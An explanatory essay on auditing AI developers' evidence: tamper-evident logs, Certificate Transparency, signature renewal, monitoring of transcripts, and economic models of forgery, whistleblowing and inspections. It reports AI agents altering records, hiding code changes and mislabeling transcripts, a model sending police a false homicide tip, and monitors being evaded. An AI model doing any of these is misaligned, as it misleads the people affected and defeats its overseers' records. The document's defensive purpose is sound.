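Copies are strong evidence because real measurements vary. If each measurement could independently take any of ten equally likely values, the chance that 20 in a row would match a particular earlier series would be 1 in 10^20.

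A search for copied data can miss copies if it doesn't look in the right places. The UK's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate ran its own statistical analysis and missed one falsified lot, because someone had copied a large block of one spreadsheet to a different position in another. Green Action's *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes the inspectorate's admission directly, although Green Action was campaigning against the use of this fuel.

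BNFL's own first review was also wrong. As the fuel was about to reach Japan, the company told The Independent that the shipment "includes no fuel with falsified data". The following May, a minister told Parliament that four of the affected fuel assemblies were in Japan, according to Hansard (2000). Green Action says BNFL told the inspectorate about the falsification on the same day the newspaper contacted the company with leaked information. Internal checks may have found the problem, but the leak probably made BNFL disclose it sooner.

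The inspectorate could not establish a motive. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the inspectorate blamed a systematic management failure and listed poor plant design, tedious work and an easily manipulated data logging system as contributing factors. Green Action thought the real cause was that the plant could not reliably make pellets to the required size.

The inspectorate and Green Action also disagreed about how much the second record proved. The inspectorate concluded that the fuel was safe because the machine had checked every pellet. Green Action objected that the machine took all its readings close to the middle of each 13-millimeter pellet, as BNFL and its customers had agreed in 1995. A later academic paper, *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry*, was more pessimistic than the inspectorate and described some of the pellets as being of unknown mass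 and quality.

An auditor can use the same three methods on AI evaluations. They can ask for the model's raw answers as well as its score, search those answers for blocks that also appear in another model's results, and check whether the chips were busy at the time. An evaluation that supposedly took 1,000 chip-hours but doesn't appear in the compute records probably didn't happen. The search for copies is now the weakest of the three methods, because a language model can invent thousands of plausible answers that don't repeat.

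### A log that reveals later changes

A *tamper-evident log* is a record that lets an outsider detect when someone has altered or deleted an entry. The simplest kind is a *hash chain*. The software hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's code to produce a new code, so each code depends on all earlier entries. The codes in this example are invented and only four characters long.

| Entry | What it records | Code of the previous entry | Code of this entry |
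|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June: evaluation started | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 June: evaluation failed | 7c1e | 04ab |
| 3 | 5 June: second evaluation passed | 04ab | e93d |
| 4 | 6 June: release approved | e93d | 51f0 |

If the company later changes entry 2 from "failed" to "passed", the entry's code changes too, say to b826. Entry 3 still contains the old code, 04ab, so anyone who checks the chain finds a mismatch.

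The company can hide the mismatch by recalculating the codes of entries 3 and 4, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is internally consistent and ends in, say, 9d27 instead of 51f0. A hash chain that stays inside the company therefore detects only careless tampering.

To guard against later changes to the log, the company sends its latest code each evening to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, all without needing to see the log. If the service stamped 51f0 on 6 June, the company can't later pass off a log that ends in 9d27 as the original. The earlier stamps also show that the changes begin at entry 2, because the altered log still matches the code from 1 June but not the one from 3 June.

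Publication works just as well as a timestamping service. In 1995 an American company, Surety, began printing a code computed from a set of records in *The New York Times* every week. Anyone who wanted to alter one of those records without detection would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

The log is stronger evidence if the company sends its codes often. If it sent only one, on 6 June, it could have rewritten entry 2 at any time in the previous three days. It could even have written all four entries that afternoon and invented the dates, because a timestamp proves only that an entry existed by a certain time. Daily stamps prevent this, since an entry dated 1 June must already be in the chain when the company sends that evening's code. If the company also adds each returned stamp to the log, the auditor knows that every entry after a stamp was written after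 that stamp was issued.

### What the chain can't detect

A company could keep two chains, one in which entry 2 reads "failed" and one in which it reads "passed", and have both stamped. Each would pass every check on its own. If the auditor sees the first and a regulator sees the second, they can discover the deception by comparing the chains' latest codes, 51f0 and 9d27, without sharing the logs. But they have to know about each other and make the comparison. It would be simpler to require the company to register a single chain publicly, so that everyone can see its latest code.

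As with a cryptographic commitment, matching codes don't show that an entry is true. BNFL's workers could have entered their copied measurements in a hash-chained log, and every code would have matched.

Omissions are no easier to detect. If an engineer ran another evaluation on 4 June outside the logging system, the four entries would still form a valid chain with no visible gap. Requiring staff to log the start of each evaluation before they run it helps a little, because a start with no result stands out and staff can't quietly drop an evaluation whose score they dislike. But an engineer who records neither the start nor the result still leaves no trace in the log.

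### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers have used public logs of this kind for years. When you visit a website, it presents a certificate in which a company called a *certificate authority* vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

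DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found signs that the intruder had tampered with the logs. It concluded that a lack of suspicious entries could not show that nothing had happened.

Google engineers responded by designing *Certificate Transparency*, in which several organizations run public certificate logs that allow additions but no changes. These logs arrange their codes in a tree instead of a chain. With four entries, the software hashes the codes of entries 1 and 2 together, does the same for 3 and 4, and hashes the two results into a single code called the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the code of entry 1 and the combined code of 3 and 4. Anyone can then recalculate the root. Such a proof needs about 20 codes in a log of a million entries and about 30 in a log of a billion.

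This arrangement would suit an auditor who samples confidential records. The AI company could publish the root each day and later prove, without revealing the other records, that each record the auditor picks was in the log that day.

Certificate Transparency also discourages authorities from leaving certificates out of its logs. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without proof of logging, and Apple adopted a similar rule that year. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but many visitors' browsers will reject it.

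The logs have exposed gaps in companies' own accounts. In 2015 Google discovered that the certificate authority Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more after searching the public logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

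A single wrong bit in one entry can make a log permanently inconsistent. This happened in 2021 to a log run by the company DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault, and the log had to stop accepting certificates.

Two features of Certificate Transparency would be hard to reproduce at an AI company. Its log entries are public, and each website's owner knows which certificates it asked for, so Google could recognize a false entry about Google. An AI company would publish only the codes, and hardly anyone outside the company knows whether a model passed an internal evaluation.

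Certificate authorities also don't control the browsers, so they can't switch off the check. An AI developer, by contrast, controls the software that runs its models. It could program that software to refuse to run any model without a logged approval, and an auditor could use attestation to confirm that this rule is active. This would prevent the developer from releasing a model with no approval on record, but the recorded approval could still be false.

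### AI agents with access to the records

Developers increasingly let AI agents run evaluations, change code and manage data. This creates a new risk, because an agent that can write to the company's systems could alter its records. Researchers at Anthropic have published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript, so that developers can measure such failures and build safeguards. These test cases don't establish how often agents do this in ordinary work.

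Many audits assume that an honest company keeps accurate records. That assumption is weaker if AI agents can edit the logs. An agent could change an entry to make its own task look finished, even if the managers want accurate logs and answer every question truthfully.

A hash chain with outside timestamps detects such a change just as it would detect one made by a person, as long as the agent makes it after the timestamp. The company can shorten the time before the timestamp, when changes go undetected, by immediately sending each entry to a separate system that accepts additions but no edits, and by keeping that system's passwords away from the agents. DigiNotar made the mistake of storing its logs where the intruder could already reach them. The separate system doesn't help if the agent writes the original entry and gets it wrong, so software that the agent can't control should record the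 results of the agent's work.

### Stolen keys and aging signatures

A company's signature on its own log doesn't prevent the company from falsifying the log, because the company holds the key and can sign whatever it likes. Signatures help an auditor when they come from outsiders, such as the timestamping service, the chip's manufacturer or a previous auditor. Anyone who steals an outsider's signing key can produce records that look as if that outsider had vouched for them.

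Even specialists can fail to protect their signing keys. In 2020 DigiCert disclosed that intruders had reached the signing key of one of its Certificate Transparency logs, and took the log out of service. The certificates in that log remained usable because browsers required entries in more than one log. An AI company could similarly have two unconnected services stamp its codes, so that a forger would need both keys.

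In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that people with physical access to some secure processors could defeat the processors' protections and produce false attestations. An AI company that owns its data centers always has that access, so an auditor who suspects deliberate deception should combine attestation with physical seals or inspections of the machines.

Signatures can also fail when the mathematics behind them turns out to be weak. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so an outsider can't tell whether any particular log depends on the weakened methods. They said that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat, so nobody has reason to discard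 existing signed records.

The announcement does matter for logs that must stay convincing for years. If a developer signs an unredacted document in December 2026 and keeps it for the five years that SB 53 requires, an inspector may need to check the signature in December 2031. Anyone who has learned to forge that kind of signature by then can backdate a forgery, and the inspector couldn't tell it from a real one by the signature alone.

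The remedy is to renew the evidence while the old signatures are still sound:

1. The company collects its log and all the timestamps it has received.
2. It hashes them together into a single code.
3. A timestamping service signs that code using one of the newer standards.
4. The inspector in 2031 checks the new signature, which proves that the old ones already existed in, say, early 2027.

In a hash chain, one new timestamp covers every earlier entry, so renewing the timestamp takes very little work. But if the hash function itself were weak, a forger might be able to construct another file with the same hash, so the company would have to rehash the whole archive with a different function.

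Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. An auditor could ask them to renew their stored timestamps as part of that work. The services that timestamp the logs must also move, because the auditor relies on their signatures.

Renewal may be necessary more than once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but a developer building a log to last for decades should make its algorithms easy to replace. It also helps if outsiders already hold copies of the codes, because a forger can't change those copies even if the signatures are broken.

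### Records that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model submitted a false tip suggesting that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

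Anthropic and the Philadelphia police then each had an accurate record of the submission, but neither knew about it. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October. The police found the submission in the website's records only after that notice, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

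Anthropic took 72 days to find the entry and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Timestamps or signatures would not have shortened the delay, because nobody had tampered with anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with others in which models submitted sensitive forms, exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

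Reading the log might not have shown a breach. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A scan for forbidden logins or purchases could have missed the tip.

The investigation of the four cybersecurity tests shows how hard it is to review every relevant transcript. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the set in August while assembling records to share with METR. METR's request therefore helped uncover the incident before METR had read anything, because staff had to look for all the relevant records.

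Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Reading each for one minute would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work. The company instead scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2 percent of the total. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

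Finding four known incidents again is only a modest test of the search. A search that misses a third of all incidents would still find all four about 20 percent of the time. The four incidents were also similar, all occurring in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so a search could find them and still miss other kinds of incidents.

An auditor can run a stronger test by planting artificial breaches in the transcripts without telling the staff who run the search. If the search finds all 59 randomly placed examples, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of breaches like them. The examples should vary widely, because the result applies only to breaches that resemble them. The auditor can also ask for a second log that records when someone reviewed each alert and what they decided.

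### Safeguards for each failure

| Failure | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The event never happened, or someone mislabeled it | Compare the entry with a record that the same team doesn't control; look for copied data; repeat the test | Records that are all false in the same way; invented data with no repeats |
| Nobody logged the event | Require a log entry before a model can run; compare the log with compute accounts | Activity on systems or chips that the auditor doesn't know about |
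| Someone changed or deleted the entry | A hash chain with frequent outside timestamps | Changes made before the next timestamp |
| Different viewers saw different versions | A single public register of codes, or viewers who compare theirs | Viewers who never compare, or who cooperate with the company |
| Someone compromised a signing key or chip, or broke the signature method | Several independent signers; physical inspection; renewal of old signatures; copies of codes held outside | Forgeries made before anyone discovers the weakness |
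| Nobody read the entry | Automated searches that the auditor tests with planted breaches; deadlines for reviewing alerts | Kinds of breach that nobody thought to look for |

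## What still works when evidence can be forged?

With hard evidence, a compliant developer can show a record that no violator could. If violators can forge that record, it no longer proves that the developer complied.

Economists model forgery by letting every type of developer send the same messages at different costs. A violator can then produce a clean log, which it could not do with hard evidence. The log costs a compliant developer nothing, but it costs a violator the *forging cost*, which is what a violator has to spend to produce evidence that looks like a compliant developer's.

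Forgery also prevents unraveling. In the earlier example, four developers had followed their release policies for 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of their models. If all four can easily produce a "90 percent" record, readers have to treat that record as the group's average, 60 percent. The best developer can no longer distinguish itself from the others, so its disclosure puts no pressure on them to disclose.

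### How much is a clean log worth?

Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a developer complied. Every compliant developer has a clean log, and a fraction f of violators forge one. After seeing a clean log, the auditor should put the chance of compliance at

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3f)

| Share of violators that forge | Chance that a developer with a clean log complied |
|---|---|
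| None | 100% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% |
| All | 70% |

If every violator forges, the auditor learns nothing from the log. An auditor who wants to be 95 percent sure can rely on the log only if at most 12 percent of violators forge. Auditors rarely know that share, so they have to work out whether forging would be worthwhile for a violator.

### When does forging pay?

Let G be what a violator gains if the auditor accepts its forged log, k the forging cost, q the chance that someone detects the forgery, and P the penalty. If a caught forger keeps its gain, forging doesn't pay when

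k + qP > G

If it forfeits the gain as well, the right-hand side falls to (1 − q)G.

Suppose an early release is worth $50 million, forging the log costs $5 million, the chance of detection is 30 percent and the penalty is $50 million. A developer that forges the log and keeps its gain even if caught would expect to pay $20 million for something worth $50 million. To deter it, the forging cost would have to exceed $35 million, the penalty $150 million or the chance of detection 90 percent. At a 30 percent chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $300,000 to the expected cost, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from making the log hard to forge.

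*Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) treats hard evidence as the special case in which producing false evidence always costs more than anyone could gain from it. By this definition, whether a log is hard evidence depends on how much a violator could gain by forging it. If forgery costs $20 million, including penalties, an auditor can trust the log when a violator stands to gain $10 million but not when the gain is $50 million.

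Forging evidence can also get cheaper with repetition. Some carmakers used software called "defeat devices" to lower a car's emissions during official tests. Once a manufacturer had developed the software, it could install it in more cars at little extra cost. An AI developer could likewise reuse a tool for falsifying logs, although each use would give someone another chance to notice.

Trusting a check more can make tampering more worthwhile, because there is no point in forging a record that nobody will check. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, derives this effect for a large group of AI agents that can tamper with the records behind their test results. Let π be an agent's confidence that someone will check the record, r how quickly the agents can alter it, and η the risk the agent sees in trying. Tampering pays only if

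πr > (1 − π)η

If r equals η, tampering pays only when an agent is more than 50 percent confident that someone will check. If r is nine times η, it pays at any confidence above 10 percent. If nobody can alter the record, r is zero and tampering never pays. Graber therefore prefers unalterable records to telling agents that nobody will check.

The more auditors rely on a log, the more a developer can gain by forging it, and the more expensive forgery must be to deter it. If a clean log raises the chance of approval from 40 to 60 percent, forging one adds $10 million to the expected value of a $50 million release. If auditors trust logs so much that a clean one raises the chance from 0 to 100 percent, forging one adds the full $50 million.

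Outsiders can only guess at k and q. For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose that specialists attack the verification system itself, which would help to measure both. If a hired team could produce a false log in two weeks and the auditors accepted it, the forging cost would probably be well below $5 million. METR's researcher at Anthropic ran a small test of this kind and fooled the company's monitors with modest effort.

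### Designing tests that developers may cheat

If the condition fails, an auditor can still learn something by changing the test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) models someone deciding whether to approve an agent that always wants approval. In the simplest version, the agent is either good or bad, and a bad agent can secretly imitate a good one at a cost c, measured as a share of the value of approval. This cost can include expected fines, so in the example above it is 20/50, or 0.4.

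A bad agent will imitate a good one if doing so raises its chance of passing by more than c. A test that nobody wants to cheat must therefore satisfy

pass rate of good agents − pass rate of bad agents ≤ c

Suppose the auditor wants to be 95 percent sure before approving anyone, and so would reject every developer if there were no test. The best test then fails every violator but passes a compliant developer only 40 percent of the time. A violator that forged its log would have a 40 percent chance of gaining $50 million, so its expected gain would be $20 million, exactly the cost of the forgery.

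An auditor would struggle to defend failing compliant developers at random. The result is more useful for showing how much it helps to make forging more expensive. Each extra $1 million in forging costs lets the auditor pass another 2 percent of compliant developers. The test is useless if developers can forge evidence secretly for free.

When there are more than two types of agent, the auditor may do better by setting the pass mark above the lowest true score it wants to approve. In one of Skreta and Perez-Richet's examples, agents have true scores of −3, 1 or 3, and the auditor wants to approve those with 1 or 3. Approval is worth 1 to an agent, and each point of exaggeration lowers its payoff by 0.2. If the pass mark is 1, the worst agent loses 0.8 by exaggerating but still gains overall, so it exaggerates and gets approved. If the pass mark is 3, the worst agent would lose 1.2, so it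 doesn't try, while the middle agent loses only 0.4 and passes.

The auditor then makes the right decision every time, but the middle agent has to lie to get the approval it deserves. Skreta and Perez-Richet worry that rewarding such lies could encourage more cheating elsewhere, so they also work out the best test that gives nobody a reason to lie. This test is less useful to the auditor, but a safety auditor should probably still choose it, because a developer that learns to exaggerate harmlessly may later exaggerate when it matters.

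An auditor is better off if they can observe how much the developer falsifies, even without knowing which results are false. They might estimate this by repeating a random sample of tests. A pass-or-fail test still works poorly, because the developer can falsify as much as the auditor will tolerate. In the 70 percent example, the developer would forge a clean log in 12 percent of the cases in which it had broken its pledge. The auditor would then be exactly 95 percent sure of each clean log and would gain nothing from the test.

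Skreta and Perez-Richet propose a test with one failing grade and many passing grades. Falsifying more results gets the developer better grades, but it also makes the auditor stop accepting some of those grades. With the right grades, these effects cancel out and the developer gains nothing by cheating. The auditor gets at least half the benefit of knowing the truth, even if forging is free.

### When a developer can exaggerate only so far

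Sometimes a developer can exaggerate its results but can't fabricate them. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender that secretly chooses how to investigate a question and then faces limits on what it can report. The paper finds that if the sender can prove news good enough to improve its position, readers should treat each message as coming from the worst type of sender able to send it.

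In his main example, there is a 25 percent chance that the truth is favorable, such as a model meeting a safety standard. The developer can send a "good news" message only if its own tests put the chance at 50 percent or more. Its payoff is 0 if readers put the chance below 40 percent, 1 if they put it at 40 percent or more but below 80, and 3 if they put it at 80 percent or more.

The developer would like to run a demanding test that leaves it either certain of failure or 80 percent confident of success. If readers believed it had done so, it would earn 0.94 on average. But it could then secretly run an easier test and report "good news" more often. Readers expect this, so they take "good news" to mean a 50 percent chance of success. The developer therefore runs a test that makes it only 50 percent confident, and earns 0.5.

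If the developer can also send a second message that requires 90 percent confidence, it switches to a more demanding test and earns 0.83. Stricter verification can therefore benefit the developer as well as its readers. Escudé also finds that readers learn the whole truth when the sender can prove only complete certainty. The model assumes that testing is free, and no real safety test gives certainty, but an auditor can still apply the reasoning by giving no credit for weak certificates and assuming that a developer ran the easiest test that would earn the certificate it shows.

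### Hearing both sides

A developer has less to gain from falsifying evidence if the auditor also hears from someone with the opposite interest. In Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, an arbiter has to settle on a number, such as the damages one party owes another. Both parties know the true figure, x. One wants a high number and the other a low one. Party i pays

c + 0.5(xᵢ − x)²

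to present the figure xᵢ, where c is the fixed cost of testifying.

If the arbiter hears only one party, that party exaggerates by 1. The arbiter expects this and subtracts 1, so the decision is correct but the party has wasted money on false evidence. If the arbiter hears both parties and averages their figures, each has half as much influence and exaggerates by 0.5. If hearing each party costs c, the total cost is c + 0.5 with one party and 2c + 0.25 with two, so hearing both is cheaper when c is below 0.25.

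For example, a developer that spent 20 percent of its compute on safety might report 21 percent. If the auditor also heard from a well-informed critic, the developer might report only 20.5 percent and the critic 19.5. The auditor could recover the true figure in either case, but only by knowing how hard it is for each side to falsify its report. Emons and Fluet assume that everyone knows this, but that is seldom true for a developer's logs.

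If the critic can answer the developer's evidence, there may be no falsification. In one equilibrium, the critic would answer any exaggeration by exaggerating the other way, so the developer tells the truth. But there is also an equilibrium in which both exaggerate, so the auditor can't count on truthful evidence. Emons and Fluet leave heavy penalties for conflicting testimony out of their model because courts rarely punish perjury.

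Kartik and Tercieux study cases where three or more people all know the truth. Suppose three engineers know whether a forbidden training run took place, and at least one slightly prefers to be honest when honesty leaves them no worse off. Under the right rules, that engineer can contradict a unanimous lie without losing anything, so the lie is unstable. Kartik and Tercieux prove that an auditor can then make any decision depend correctly on the truth, provided that, whatever the decision, at least two of the engineers would prefer a different one. Small payments are enough to ensure this.

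The procedure isn't practical, because for some conflicting answers it lets whoever names the largest number choose the outcome. It also assumes that each engineer acts alone, so the proof doesn't apply if all three agree on a story and stick to it.

It is also not always enough for false evidence to cost more than true evidence. Kartik and Tercieux give the example of an employer who wants to hire the ablest worker and knows that able workers find education easier. The employer can't identify that worker unless somebody pays for education, because getting none is cheapest for every worker. Similarly, an expensive safety certificate would distinguish compliant developers only if they bought it.

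### Records that outsiders hold

Records held by outsiders make forgery harder because the developer has to get them changed or make its own log match them. If a developer does a forbidden training run on rented chips and deletes it from its job log, the cloud provider's invoice still includes the chip-hours. If the developer relabels the run as customer service, its customers' bills won't add up to that much use. If it says the chips were idle, the power company's readings may show that they were running. It could attribute the hours to a permitted job that ran on other chips, but the chip seller's records limit how many other chips it could have had. The engineers who started the run also know what it was.

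How much each record adds depends on whether its holder is independent. Suppose every violator forges its own log, so a clean log leaves the auditor 70 percent confident that the developer complied. Each outside record holder always confirms a true log, but also confirms a forged one 20 percent of the time, either because its records are too coarse to reveal the forgery or because it is helping the developer. The table gives the auditor's confidence after every outsider has confirmed the log. The last column assumes a 10 percent chance that the developer controls all the outsiders and a 90 percent chance that they are independent.

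| Outsiders that confirm the log | All independent | All acting together | 10% chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 92.1% | 95.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 92.1% | 95.9% |

Asking more outsiders adds nothing if they all act together. Even a 10 percent chance that the developer controls them keeps the auditor's confidence below 96 percent. After asking three outsiders, the auditor would learn more by investigating their ties to the developer than by asking seven more.

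Those ties are often close. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Microsoft has done both for OpenAI. Chip sellers want future orders, and many employees own shares in the developer they work for. Customers are more independent but know only about their own use. A power company has little reason to lie for a developer, but some data centers generate their own electricity.

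The auditor should get each record directly from its holder, and no one else should be able to block its release. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two parties appear in the same piece of evidence and either can block its release. If each party's quality is independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, each blocks the release whenever its own quality is below 0.38. They therefore release the evidence only when both qualities are at least 0.38, which happens about 38 percent of the time. A contract that lets either the developer or its cloud provider keep invoices confidential could have a similar effect.

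Honest records can also disagree. If each outsider's record wrongly conflicts with a true log 5 percent of the time, an auditor who asks three independent outsiders will find at least one false conflict for 14 percent of compliant developers. A conflict is a reason to investigate, and the auditor shouldn't treat it as proof of forgery.

### Whistleblowers and bounties

A forgery gets riskier as more people know about it. If each person has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it within a year, the chance of exposure that year is 23 percent with five people and 64 percent with 20. A developer can reduce this risk by telling fewer people, but may struggle to keep several sets of records consistent with so few.

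The leaks about Sellafield's fuel measurements and OpenAI's compute pledge show that insiders sometimes speak out, but we can't tell how often they stay silent because we can't count secrets that haven't leaked.

Legal protection affects whether people report violations. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, so a contractor who noticed an unlisted training run would have to rely on other laws for protection.

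Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for people who disclose unaccounted compute or theft. A bounty has to outweigh what the person risks, so an employee with a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million in shares would need at least $1 million. Under US securities law, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Even 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine would be only $300,000, so a useful bounty would need larger fines or another source of money.

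Bounties also reward false accusations, and an insider can forge evidence against a compliant developer. The auditor should use a tip to decide which records to examine, then look for confirmation from someone with no share in the bounty.

### Several audit teams

If one audit team misses a forgery 40 percent of the time, three independent teams will all miss it only 6.4 percent of the time. But if all three rely on the same monitoring software, and the developer has altered that software, they may all miss the forgery. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the teams at their highest assurance level to share no dependencies.

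The Sellafield case offers some support for using several reviewers, since BNFL and the nuclear inspectorate each missed some of the falsified data. BNFL's customer, Kansai Electric, found suspicious lots with a different method and had more reason than BNFL to look for problems.

Several teams can corroborate each other only if their work overlaps. OpenAI's four outside assessors each have a separate task, so one won't necessarily check another's findings.

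Overlap between two teams' findings also lets auditors estimate how many breaches they have missed. Suppose one team finds eight breaches, another finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's breaches, so it probably found about half of all breaches, which suggests a total of 12. Together the teams found ten, leaving about two undiscovered. If a forgery hides the same breaches from both teams, this estimate will be too low.

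Developers usually choose and pay their auditors, so several audit teams may share a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a nonprofit body to oversee auditors and revoke their accreditation when necessary. These proposals address the right problem, but they come from other industries and have little record in AI.

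### Surprise inspections

A surprise inspection makes forgery harder because the developer has to keep its false records consistent all the time. If it needs ten days to forge matching job logs, access records and staff schedules, it could do so with two weeks' notice but not with two days'.

Zou's air-pollution study supports only part of this argument, because it showed that people respond to predictable checks but did not involve forged records. Defeat devices are a closer comparison, because they detected when a test was under way. A developer that can recognize an auditor's account could give it a safer version of a model, so auditors should run some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

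The main objection to inspections is that they require the developer's cooperation. Security staff have to let the inspector into the building, and engineers have to provide access to the systems, which may give others time to change the records. Many developers also rent space in data centers owned by cloud companies, which would have to agree too. A contract can settle these permissions in advance and require the developer to hand over a copy of its logs as soon as the inspector arrives. The auditor can request the outsiders' records afterward, when the developer can no longer change its logs to match them.
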